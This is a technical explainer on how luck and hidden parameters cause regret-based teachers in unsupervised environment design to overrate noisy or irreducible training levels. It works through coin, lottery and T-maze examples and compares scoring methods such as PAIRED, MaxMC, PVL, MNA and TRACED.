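# How randomness and hidden factors mislead regret-based task generators

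## Regret as a guide to what an agent should practise next

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Most training happens in simulators, where engineers can change the environment, so someone has to choose which versions the agent practises on. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a second program makes this choice by generating or selecting training tasks, and it changes the tasks as the agent improves.

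Many of these programs look for tasks with high regret, those where the agent earns much less than it could. This works well when a shortfall means the agent still has something to learn. But if the outcome depends on luck, or on a fact the agent can't observe, the agent may fall short even with nothing left to learn, and training can drift towards noisy tasks that teach nothing.

### A maze and its teacher

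Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named UED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and tested it on mazes. Each maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a border of wall, which leaves 169 tiles free. A program called the teacher places the agent on its first move, the goal on its second, and up to 50 blocks of wall after that. The agent being trained, called the student, then has to find the goal while seeing only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it is facing. The student earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T if it finds the goal at step M of an episode that lasts at most T steps, and 0 if it never finds it.

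Each finished maze is a level, which is one concrete training task specified by a setting θ of the simulator's free parameters (here the positions of the student, goal and walls). The student's policy π assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the student has seen and done so far in the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted a little. U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, averaged over any randomness in the level and the policy.

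The student's narrow view makes the maze partially observable, so two mazes that differ only behind a distant wall look the same until the student gets there. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that, in the standard form of the problem, the simulator doesn't show the student θ itself either.

Regret compares the student with the best that any policy could do on the same level. In the form that Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use, it comes to this:

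Regret(π, θ) = Best(θ) − U(π, θ), where Best(θ) is the largest value of U(π′, θ) over all policies π′.

Much of the trouble with regret comes from how Best(θ) is defined. It is defined for the single level θ, so the policy that attains it may be useless on every other level. The definition also does not require that a student could have known to follow that policy.

### Dull levels and impossible ones

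The simplest teacher is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random without regard to the student. In the maze simulator, these levels have blocks scattered over the floor and hardly ever a corridor or a dead end, so the student learns to step round obstacles and little more. The problem gets worse when a simulator has more ways to build a level, because a smaller share of the possible levels is worth practising on.

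A teacher that simply minimises the student's return, an obvious alternative to using regret, can fully meet its objective by sealing the goal behind walls. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the teacher could push. They increased the teacher's strength in steps over 300 rounds of training. Once the teacher reached full strength, the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

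Regret deals with both problems by subtracting the student's return from the best possible return. In the sealed maze both returns are 0, so the regret is 0. In an open room that the student already crosses by the shortest path, the student gets the best possible return, which is close to 1, so the regret is again 0. A teacher that maximises regret has to find levels that some policy could handle better than the student does now.

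The teacher also has a reason to start with easy mazes. With an episode limit of 250 steps, the best policy gets a return of 0.964 in a maze whose goal is 10 steps away, but only 0.64 when the goal is 100 steps away. If a student fails in both, its regret is higher in the short maze, so the teacher favours that one and turns to the longer maze after the student has learned the short one. The result is a curriculum that puts easier lessons before harder ones.

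Training with a regret-maximising teacher helped students solve human-designed mazes that they had not trained on. These students solved one maze, the Labyrinth, in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Students whose teacher sought low returns solved the Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved the other maze, while students trained with domain randomisation solved neither. These figures are rough because they come from ten attempts in each of five training runs.

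### What minimax regret promises

A teacher that raises regret and a student that lowers it are playing a game, and the theory of UED studies the outcome. It borrows a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions when the odds are unknown. Jiang explains the rule with an ice-cream vendor who has to order stock before seeing the weather. The table shows the vendor's profit in dollars, and the last column shows the most profit each order could lose compared with the best order for the day.

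| Order | Cold day | Warm day | Hot day | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 200 |

Minimax regret, the rule of making the largest regret as small as possible, selects the large order. Two more familiar rules, choosing the best average and choosing the best worst case, would select the medium order. Its average is $400 if the three kinds of weather are equally likely, compared with $383 for the large order. Minimax regret doesn't use a forecast, so the choice is the same for a vendor in a cold town as for one in a hot town. This is a strength when no forecast is available, but otherwise a weakness.

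In UED, the orders correspond to policies and the kinds of weather to levels. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. If the teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the student's policy is a minimax regret policy.

Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimises its maximum regret succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated and that some single policy can succeed on all those levels. In one of their examples, a steady policy earns 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success. Five rival policies each earn 100 on four levels and fail the remaining one, earning 0. The rivals have the higher average over random levels, at 80 against 75. Minimax regret selects the steady policy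 because its regret is 25 on every level, while each rival has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

Choosing tasks by regret is attractive for safety as well as for skill. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Under domain randomisation, the mouse can score well by heading for the corner and ignoring the cheese. A regret-maximising teacher would move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of minimax regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels, provided the student can observe which level it is in.

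However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the regret-seeking methods beat domain randomisation but still produced some corner-seeking mice.

*SPADE* (2026) still uses this idea, pairing a reasoning agent with a program that designs environments and rewarding that program according to regret. It also proves that the agent is optimal on every environment at every pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises over strategies). The proof's assumptions guarantee that a single policy is best on all environments at once. That premise, which is close to the one in the 2020 proof, is reasonable for puzzles that a good enough solver can always work out, but it fails when two levels look alike and call for different actions.

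### Two ways to build the teacher

Computing Best(θ) means solving the level first, which is why *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments. Practical teachers instead rank levels by a score, usually an estimate of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the usual estimates miss challenging levels and that this problem worsens as environments get larger. They propose a replacement.

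PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method Dennis and colleagues used in their mazes, estimates regret by comparing the student with a second agent. A generator builds a level, and both the student, called the protagonist, and the second agent, called the antagonist, attempt it. The regret estimate is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. In a sealed maze both agents receive no reward, so the generator gains nothing by building one. Since the antagonist's expected return cannot exceed the best possible return, the expected difference is never greater than the true regret.

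This estimate can badly understate the student's regret, though. The proof for PAIRED requires the generator and the antagonist to make their best joint response to the student. Jiang notes that without this condition, the game has other equilibria. For example, the student and the antagonist might both solve one level perfectly while the generator keeps proposing it. Random starting points for the agents and noise in the generator seem to prevent this in practice.

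*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced Robust PLR (Prioritized Level Replay), which needs no trained generator and instead keeps a store of levels. With a fixed probability, it draws a new random level, lets the student attempt it without learning from the attempt, computes a score, and stores the level if the score is high enough. The rest of the time, it takes a high-scoring level from the store, trains the student on it and updates the score.

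There is a theoretical argument for discarding the experience from fresh random levels and training only on stored ones. Suppose that a regret-maximising teacher supplies a fraction p of the training levels and a random teacher supplies the rest. Jiang and colleagues proved that at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the smallest achievable, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower limits of the return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the split is even, this bound equals 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. The gap vanishes when p = 1. Training only on stored levels amounts to setting p = 1, assuming that the score equals the regret.

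### What more data can settle

A student may do badly on a level because it has not practised enough, or because nobody could do better with the same information. The literature on uncertainty has standard terms for a similar contrast. Uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from ignorance and aleatoric if it comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up only the second answer.

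Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common measure of epistemic uncertainty does not fit the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as reducible by more data and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. In Young's construction, a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the answer to one question. All the training data come from a different question, whose answers are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. A million of these answers give the learner no information about the bit, but one answer to the first question reveals it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what data the learner can collect. Young distinguishes three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and uncertainty that only a different source of data removes.

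*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) counts a parameter of the environment as aleatoric when the student's observations so far do not determine its value. Its example is ice on a road. Whether a stretch of road is icy is a physical fact that a thermometer in the right place might reveal, but a driver who cannot see the ice in advance has only the odds to go by. An aleatoric parameter in this sense may be random or merely hidden. The student cannot tell which, but the formula for regret treats the two cases very differently.

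### The tossed coin and the fixed coin

For example, in a game with one move, the student guesses heads or tails and receives 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that the student guesses heads.

In the first version, the tossed coin, the simulator tosses a fair coin during the episode. The expected return is 0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q), which is 0.5 for any q. No policy does better, so Best(θ) is 0.5 and every student's regret is 0.

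In the second version, the fixed coin, the face is a hidden parameter of the level. There are now two levels, heads and tails, and the student sees the same blank screen in both. The policy "always guess heads" earns 1 on the heads level simply because it happens to suit that level, so Best(θ) is 1 there. It is also 1 on the tails level, where "always guess tails" earns 1. A student that guesses heads with probability q therefore has a regret of 1 − q on the heads level and q on the tails level. Guessing evenly gives a regret of 0.5 on each level. Always guessing heads gives 0 on the heads level and 1 on the tails level, which also averages 0.5. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at q = 0.5, so guessing evenly is the minimax regret policy, with a worst-case regret of 0.5.

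If the two faces come up equally often, the student's experience is the same in both versions. The student guesses on a blank screen and is right half the time, and practice does not help with either coin. Yet the true regret is 0 in one version and 0.5 in the other.

The two versions can be the same program. Simulators usually derive their random events from a starting number, the seed, and level replay typically works with simulators of this kind. If the seed is part of the level, replaying the level repeats the toss, so the coin is fixed. If the simulator draws a new seed for every episode, the coin is tossed afresh. In Young's terms, the fixed coin calls for a different source of data. The student can never learn the next face by guessing on fresh levels, but could learn it from one look under the cup or a second try on a level it could recognise.

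This can cause three faults, each of which leads to a different kind of repair. With the coin toss, the teacher can overestimate regret. The true regret is 0, but a teacher that subtracts the student's average reward, 0.5, from the best reward on record, 1, will compute a regret of 0.5 and keep selecting the level.

With the fixed coin, the teacher can compute regret perfectly and still choose the wrong tasks. The regret of 0.5 is real but irreducible, meaning that no policy with the student's information can remove it. The assumption that one policy succeeds wherever success is possible no longer holds, so a teacher that maximises regret may keep returning to the coin instead of setting mazes the student could learn to solve.

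The remaining fault is a shifted training distribution. The teacher chooses levels based on what the student has learned, and those levels affect what the student learns next. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) identifies this coupling as a source of instability in its own right. When levels have hidden parameters, the coupling can also change how often each parameter value appears in training. Suppose the fixed coin shows tails nine times in ten in deployment. Always guessing tails would earn 0.9 there. But in the only equilibrium of the regret game, the teacher supplies heads and tails equally often and the student guesses each equally often, which earns the student 0.5. In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues called this mismatch between training and deployment "curriculum-induced covariate shift" (CICS).

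## How luck inflates an estimate of regret

A teacher that keeps selecting the tossed coin has a bad estimate of regret, since the coin's true regret is 0. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) attribute the weak results of regret-based teachers to bad estimates. They found that regret worked well as a guide in a setting where they could compute it, but that the usual approximations were unreliable.

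Best(θ) is the best policy's average return over both lucky and unlucky episodes. A teacher that hasn't solved the level doesn't have that policy, so it has to estimate Best(θ) from the returns it can observe, and it often uses the highest one. This is reasonable on a level without randomness, because actions that succeeded once will succeed every time, but on a random level the highest return may come from a lucky episode.

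### The best of several attempts

The argument that PAIRED never overestimates regret applies to the expected returns of its two agents. In their experiments, however, Dennis and colleagues used a different formula. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the generator's reward is

Estimate = (highest return in the antagonist's k attempts) − (average return over the protagonist's attempts).

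Dennis and colleagues took the maximum because they found that it reduced noise and gave the generator more accurate credit for difficult but solvable levels. Suppose that the antagonist reaches the goal of a deterministic maze in 30% of its attempts, and that reaching the goal earns a return of 1, the best possible. The antagonist's average return is 0.3, but the highest of four returns is 1 with a probability of 0.76, so the maximum is usually a much better estimate of the best possible return.

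On the tossed coin, the same formula can give a positive estimate even though the true regret is zero. The antagonist wins each guess with probability 0.5, whatever it has learned. It loses all k guesses with probability 2^(−k), so the highest of its k returns is 1 − 2^(−k) on average. The protagonist's average return is 0.5, so the expected estimate is 0.5 − 2^(−k), which is 0 for one attempt, 0.25 for two, 0.44 for four and 0.499 for ten.

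Extra attempts move this estimate further from the truth, although they usually make an estimate more accurate. The estimate approaches 0.5, which is the true regret of the fixed coin. Taking the maximum amounts to assuming that every coin is fixed and that any win already seen can be repeated.

The estimate can exceed the regret of the fixed version. For example, a lottery ticket might pay 1 with probability 0.01 and leave the student nothing to decide. The regret is 0 whether the draw happens during the episode or is fixed in advance, since no policy can change the result. But with enough attempts the antagonist will get a winning ticket, and the estimate then approaches 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

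Dennis and colleagues were right that the maximum reduces noise. With ten attempts at the coin, the antagonist's average has a standard deviation of 0.16, while its maximum has one of 0.03. But the maximum is biased, so it consistently gives the wrong value.

Training a generator on such an estimate also favors easy ways of raising it. When Jiang and colleagues used PAIRED to design tracks for a racing game, it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Luck played no part in that result, but in a simulator with random outcomes, the generator would have another easy way to raise the estimate.

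### The best return on record

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it needs a score that it can compute from the student alone. One common choice is Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), which compares the student with its own best result:

MaxMC = average over the steps t of [R_max − V(o_t)].

R_max is the highest return the student has obtained on the level. V is the value function, a part of the student that learns to predict the remaining return, and V(o_t) is its prediction at step t. Mead and colleagues note that MaxMC suits only environments that give their reward at the final step, because R_max covers the whole episode while V covers only what remains.

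The coin game has one step, and an accurate value function predicts 0.5. Before the student's first win, R_max is 0, so the score is −0.5. The first win raises R_max to 1 and the score to 0.5, where it stays because R_max never falls. The student has a 97% chance of winning at least once in five attempts.

After n attempts, MaxMC's expected score is 0.5 − 2^(−n), which is PAIRED's formula with n in place of k. But PAIRED makes a new set of attempts each time, whereas MaxMC keeps the student's highest return from all earlier attempts. Each replay of a noisy level gives the student another chance to raise that record by luck, and later attempts can't lower it. After a single win on the lottery ticket, the score stays at 0.99.

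### Better than predicted

The other common score, positive value loss (PVL), uses no best return at all. It measures how far the student exceeds the predictions of its own value function. At each step, the prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The error is positive when the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. PVL adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with 0, and takes the average:

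PVL = average over the steps t of max(0, δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later errors get.

When the student wins the coin toss, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When it loses, the error is −0.5, which PVL counts as 0. The average score is therefore 0.25. Since 0.5 is the correct prediction, this score comes entirely from the spread of outcomes around it.

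The original version of PLR used the absolute size of these totals, called the L1 value loss, and Jiang and colleagues warned that this could push training towards policies with highly variable results. Counting only the positive totals does little to help. If the predictions are right on average, the positive and negative totals cancel, so dropping the negative ones halves every score and leaves the ranking of levels unchanged. For the coin, the L1 value loss is 0.5 and the PVL is 0.25.

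### Why the coin wins the ranking

A teacher's scores only have to put levels in the right order, so inflating them all equally does no harm. To check whether the inflation is equal, consider first a level with no luck. The student chooses between two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If the student presses the rewarding button 90% of the time, its expected return is 0.9. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 0.1.

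The table gives the expected scores for this level and for the levels with luck. These scores hold if the value function is accurate, PAIRED's two agents are equally skilled, and the student has won at least once by the time MaxMC is computed.

| Level | True regret | PAIRED, best of 4 | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed coin | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Buttons, student right 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
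| Buttons, student right 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Lottery ticket, 1% chance of winning | 0 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A student that presses the buttons at random gets the same three scores on them as on the coin. As it learns the buttons, their scores fall towards 0, while the coin's scores stay the same. When the student presses the buttons correctly 90% of the time, all three scores rank the coin higher, even though the student can still improve on the buttons but not on the coin.

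With PVL, no one-move level with a reward of 1 or 0 can score higher than the coin. If the student succeeds on such a level with probability p, a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, so the expected PVL is p(1 − p). This is at most 0.25, which is the coin's score. Some researchers propose replacing regret with learnability, which is also defined as p(1 − p).

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 random levels are coins and that the store holds 50 levels. Under domain randomisation, coins would make up 5% of training. A teacher that ranked the 1,000 levels by MaxMC would fill its store with coins once the student had won on each coin and could solve every other level more than half the time.

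### Averages instead of maxima

PAIRED could avoid the inflation by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's average return. For any number of attempts, the expected value of this difference is the true gap between the two agents' expected returns, which is 0 in the coin example.

This version's estimate can fall far short of the true regret in the maze that the antagonist solves 30% of the time, because the average doesn't show that a return of 1 is possible. The estimate is also noisy. With k attempts per agent, its standard deviation on the coin is the square root of 0.5/k, which is 0.35 for four attempts. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 50 attempts per agent, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 200.

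Noise matters more when a teacher picks the highest scores out of many. If the teacher tries 1,000 coins with four attempts per agent, the antagonist will win every time and the protagonist will lose every time on about four of them. Each of those coins gets a score of 1, the highest possible, even though the estimate is unbiased for any single level. Unlike MaxMC's mistake, this one doesn't last. When the teacher measures the same coins again, their scores average 0.

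### Scores and success in robot navigation

Rutherford and colleagues checked how the usual scores behave in a more realistic task. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map, with walls filling up to 60% of it. The robot receives laser range readings, its own speed and the direction of the goal.

They ran the best student that PLR with MaxMC had produced on randomly generated levels. From these runs they chose 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the student again on the chosen levels, in ten parallel copies of 512 steps each, and compared the average scores with how often it succeeded.

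MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, which is highest on levels that the student solves about half the time. It rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels that the student could already solve. On solvable levels, true regret falls as success rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones.

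The levels that the teachers stored during training fit this picture better than the slight correlation would suggest. Averaged over training, the levels in PLR's stores had a mean success rate of 85% with PVL and 84% with MaxMC, and a median of at least 96% with both. ACCEL, a relative of PLR that makes new levels by editing high-scoring old ones, had a mean of 97% with MaxMC.

Rutherford and colleagues suggest that poor value estimates are a likely cause. The robot sees little of the map, so its value function predicts the outcome of an episode poorly. Suppose the student always solves a one-step level and earns 1, but its value function predicts 0.6. MaxMC and PVL are then both 0.4, although the true regret is 0.

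A better value function would correct this error by lowering the mastered level's score to 0, but it would not change the coin's score of 0.5 or 0.25, which is already calculated with perfect predictions.

To test whether regret itself was at fault, Rutherford and colleagues also trained students with what they called an oracle. It scored each level as 1 − p, where p is the student's measured success rate, and drew only levels whose goal the robot could reach. A perfect policy always succeeds on such levels, so 1 − p is close to the true regret.

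They judged the students mainly on their worst levels. For each student, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran ten episodes on each, and picked out the levels where that student did worst. They then ran the student on those levels again and recorded its success rate. The second run guards against a selection effect like the one with the 1,000 coins, because the student may have done badly on some levels only through bad luck.

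The oracle was the only method whose students matched those trained on learnability, both on their worst levels and on a set of hand-designed maps. PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation all fell short. This is good evidence that poor estimates were limiting regret-based teachers in JaxNav. The oracle used a different training procedure from PLR, with many extra test runs to measure p. But when Rutherford and colleagues put PVL into that same procedure, it did worse than learnability, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

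The oracle's advantage came from knowing which levels were solvable. When Rutherford and colleagues used the same formula to choose from all levels, it performed poorly, because an impossible level has p = 0 and gets the top score of 1.

Luck would also inflate the oracle's estimate of regret. The oracle uses 1 − p, which equals regret only when the best policy never loses. That holds for solvable levels in the study because all the environments are deterministic. In the coin-toss example, a win is always possible, so the level counts as solvable and 1 − p gives it a score of 0.5, even though no policy can win more than half the time.

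Another test by Rutherford and colleagues suggests that better estimates of regret may not be enough, even without luck. They tried a score that approximates true regret but gives 0 to levels the student never solves. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from level to level. Where levels have hidden parameters, as with the fixed coin, even exact regret can favour levels that teach nothing.

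### A bound that needs repeatable outcomes

Mead and colleagues also keep regret as the target, and they trace the missed hard levels to a flaw in each of the usual estimates. PVL rises when the student does better than predicted, but on a hard level the student tends to do worse. MaxMC needs at least one good run, which the student seldom has on the hardest levels. PAIRED's antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so an unfamiliar obstacle is likely to stop both and leave no gap between their returns.

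Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), starts from a lower bound on regret. Suppose an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and let V(s) be the true expected return from state s if the student carries on with its current policy. On a deterministic level, another policy could repeat the student's first t actions, collect the same rewards, arrive at the same state s_t and then carry on as the student would. The best possible return must be at least what this policy earns. Since t can be any step of the episode,

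Regret ≥ max over t of [r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(t−1)r_{t−1} + γ^t V(s_t)] − V(s_0).

For example, if the student wanders by chance into a corridor that leads straight to the goal, V rises sharply there. The bound counts this rise as regret, because the student could have headed for the corridor on purpose.

This argument fails for the coin. V(s_0) is 0.5, and after a winning guess the largest value in the brackets is 1, so the formula gives a regret of 0.5 or more. After a losing guess it gives 0, so its average is 0.25. The true regret is 0. Repeating a winning guess would win again only if the coin landed the same way.

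The score MNA uses in training differs from this bound because a learned value function can be too optimistic. The score replaces V(s_0) with the reward the student earned over the next n steps plus the predicted value of the state it reached. It then blends the results for different n, using a constant λ as PVL does, and averages over the episode. A level the student has never solved gets a score of 0.

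On a one-move level, the MNA score is 0 after a win and λV(s_0) after a loss. The expected score is 0.25λ for the coin and 0.09λ for the buttons that the student gets right 90% of the time, so the coin still scores higher. These are the PVL scores multiplied by λ. MNA measures how far results fall below the prediction, while PVL measures how far they rise above it, and on a one-move level with accurate predictions these amounts are equal on average.

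In longer levels the two scores can produce very different results. Mead and colleagues tested students in mazes where they had to fetch a key and unlock a door. With PLR as the teacher, students trained with MNA solved 84% of the test mazes on average, compared with 29% for MaxMC and 3% for PVL. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, MNA had no such advantage. MNA and MaxMC both reached 36% with PLR, while with ACCEL MaxMC reached 51% and MNA 21%.

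They also trained a generator to raise each score directly. When the target was PVL or MaxMC, the students did no better than under domain randomisation and usually did worse. An unreliable score may do more harm when used to train a generator than when used to sort random levels, because the generator can learn to build the levels that the score overrates.

Neither the mazes nor Sokoban has random outcomes, so the results support MNA as a way to find hard levels in deterministic environments but don't test its weakness on the coin.

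### When unpredictability counts as regret

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that PVL leaves out part of regret. They split regret into an error in the value estimate, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in future value. The future part depends on where actions lead, so a learned model of the environment will misjudge it if its predictions are wrong. To capture this, they train a model to predict the student's next observation and add its error to the score:

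TRACED estimate = PVL + α × (average prediction error over the episode).

The weight α is 1 in their mazes and 1.5 in a task where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground.

This added term raises the score of levels with random transitions. Suppose that after the guess, a single pixel on the screen shows how the coin landed, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In the mazes, the prediction error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual pixel values. Any prediction between 0 and 1 gives an average error of 0.5, however long the model trains, so the coin's score rises from 0.25 to 0.75. If the next screen in the button level depends only on the button, the model learns to predict it and the score stays at 0.09.

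The walking task uses squared errors instead. The best prediction is 0.5, which still leaves an average error of 0.25. The randomness doesn't have to affect the student's reward in either case. A flickering lamp in the corner of a maze would also raise the score.

Cho and colleagues justify the term by proving that the misjudgement of future value is at most a constant times the prediction error. This is only an upper limit, so a large prediction error doesn't imply a large misjudgement. A model that gives heads and tails equal odds describes the coin perfectly and misjudges nothing, but any single guess at the pixel will sometimes be wrong. They also prove that adding the term with the right weight makes the estimate of regret more accurate in the worst case, but this theorem treats the upper limit as if it were the actual misjudgement.

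TRACED also gives a level credit if the scores of other levels fall after the student trains on it. This measure, called co-learnability, could in principle help against the coin, because guessing at a coin teaches the student nothing it can use on other levels. But in a version of JaxNav with several robots, co-learnability averaged only about 0.05. A bonus of that size would not make up for the coin's 0.66 lead over the buttons.

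In Cho and colleagues' deterministic mazes, students trained with TRACED solved 66% of the test mazes on average after 10,000 updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL, the method TRACED builds on. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the prediction term. In one set of runs, removing the term cut the success rate from 70% to 40%, but another set with α at 0 reached 60%. Setting α to 100, so that prediction error dominated the ranking, lowered the success rate to 7%. Even in a deterministic maze, the next observation can be hard to predict because each step may bring unseen tiles into view.

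Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction term may become noisy when transitions are highly random. On the coin, the term also biases the score, adding 0.5 on average, and further training doesn't remove this bias. Their experiments didn't vary how random the transitions were, so they don't show how far this would distort a curriculum in practice.

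## Regret that no policy can remove

A perfect estimator would stop a teacher from choosing the tossed coin but not the fixed coin, whose regret of 0.5 is real. That regret measures the student against a policy that suits the hidden face. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that the best policy for an agent with privileged information is generally unattainable for an agent that sees less.

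Beukman and colleagues therefore fault the goal of minimax regret itself. They argue that a teacher that measures regret exactly can end up choosing only levels on which the student has nothing left to learn, while neglecting levels the student could still learn. They call this regret stagnation.

### Two mazes that look the same

Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The student moves left or right once. It receives 1 if it chooses the side with the goal and −1 otherwise, and the episode ends.

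This is the fixed coin with the gap between winning and losing doubled. A student that goes left with probability q has a regret of 2 − 2q in the left-goal maze and 2q in the right-goal maze. Guessing evenly is again the minimax regret policy. It earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1 in both mazes.

MaxMC overestimates regret for the coin toss, but its estimate is exactly right for the T-maze, so the usual estimates don't cause this problem. Once the student has guessed correctly, its highest return on that level is 1 and an accurate value function predicts 0, so the score is 1.

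Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so even one that the student has never solved has less regret than a T-maze. A teacher that maximises regret will choose the two T-mazes equally often and never choose an ordinary maze. The even split prevents the student from predicting which side the goal is on. If the left-goal maze came up more often, the student would learn to go left and its average regret would fall.

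This is a Nash equilibrium, and it remains one whatever the student does in ordinary mazes. A student that solves them all and a student that walks in circles both have a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret ranks them equally. Since training no longer includes ordinary mazes, which kind of student it produces depends on chance and the student's starting point.

The T-mazes also show why the 2020 proof has to assume that one policy can succeed on every solvable level. Mead and colleagues restate the proof's guarantee with conditions on the rewards alone, but both T-mazes are solvable and the student at equilibrium still fails half the time in each.

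The student can also stagnate later in training. Suppose the training set contains both the ordinary mazes and the fixed coin, whose regret is only 0.5. The teacher starts with mazes the student fails, and the student improves until its regret in every maze is at most 0.5. After that, no maze has higher regret than the coin. In a maze worth 0.9, a regret of 0.5 means the student reaches the goal in only 44% of its attempts.

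More reliable training would not help, because stagnation happens when training reaches its equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, proved that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by a small change. Earlier methods had no such proof. With exact regret on ordinary mazes, their method also did better on the hardest solvable levels than any other method they tested, so exact regret can be an excellent guide when there are no T-mazes.

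Their teacher gets a bonus for spreading its choices, which reduces stagnation but does not eliminate it. Apart from a small minimum probability for every level, the teacher's best response to a given student is to choose each level in proportion to exp(regret/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 0.1, a T-maze comes up 2.7 times as often as an ordinary maze that the student never solves, and about 240 times as often as a maze whose regret has dropped to 0.45. Ordinary mazes therefore stay in training at first but become rare before the student has mastered them. A larger α slows this decline but moves the teacher towards domain randomisation. Beukman and colleagues likewise expected a stronger bonus to improve results but not remove the core limitation.

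### Dividing regret into two parts

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in 2025 that average regret divides exactly into a part that training can remove and a part that it can't. For a student with policy π and a mix of levels Λ,

average regret of π on Λ = (R* − R) + I.

R is the student's average return on Λ, and R* is the highest average return any single policy can achieve there with the student's information. The removable shortfall is R* − R. The irreducible regret, I, is the smallest average regret any such policy can have on Λ. It equals the average of Best(θ) over the mix, minus R*.

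The table applies this to the mazes. The student guesses evenly in every T-maze.

| Levels in the mix | Average regret | Removable shortfall | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary maze that the student never solves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both T-mazes, equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both T-mazes, goal on the left 90% of the time | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The left-goal T-maze only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

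A teacher that ranks levels by regret counts both the reducible and irreducible parts, so it ranks a T-maze where training can remove no regret above a maze where training could remove 0.9. The three T-maze rows also show that irreducible regret is a property of a mix of levels. The same student has a regret of 1 in each row, but how much of it training could remove depends on how often the goal is on the left. Calculations on a single level can't show this, because the irreducible part is 0 for any level taken alone.

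Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, derive the same quantity for one decision between two actions. Let d be the difference between the returns of the two actions, which may vary with the hidden facts. Then

irreducible regret = ½ × (average of |d| − |average of d|).

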